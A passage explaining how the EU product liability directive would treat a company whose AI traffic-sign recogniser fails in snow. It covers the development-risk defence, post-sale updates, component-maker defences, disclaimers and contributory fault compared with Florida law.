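A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It does not matter whether the company itself knew or whether its competitors tested in snow. A developer might use this defence for a failure that researchers first described years later. It would not work for a dataset with no snow, because a few days of winter driving would have revealed the problem. Member states may remove the defence, in some cases only for particular kinds of product.

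If the company can still update the recogniser after the sale, the defence also depends on what becomes discoverable while it keeps that control. The company cannot blame a defect on events after the sale if the cause was its own update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If it learns during the first winter that customers' cars are failing to recognise signs, it therefore has a strong reason to retrain the recogniser or switch it off in snow.

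The company has a better defence if the carmaker was responsible for the mismatch. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the carmaker's instructions. If the carmaker ordered a recogniser for dry roads in daylight and then fitted it to cars for Finland without limiting its use, the carmaker alone may be liable.

The company cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person. A statement such as "Not for use in snow" may affect the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, but a clause disclaiming liability for crashes in snow would not affect the injured person's claim.

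The directive also treats a driver's carelessness differently than Florida law does. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability can fall because the injured person was at fault, but not because someone else was. If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in the EU and the court found the car defective, the two bystanders could recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then seek part of it from the driver under national law.
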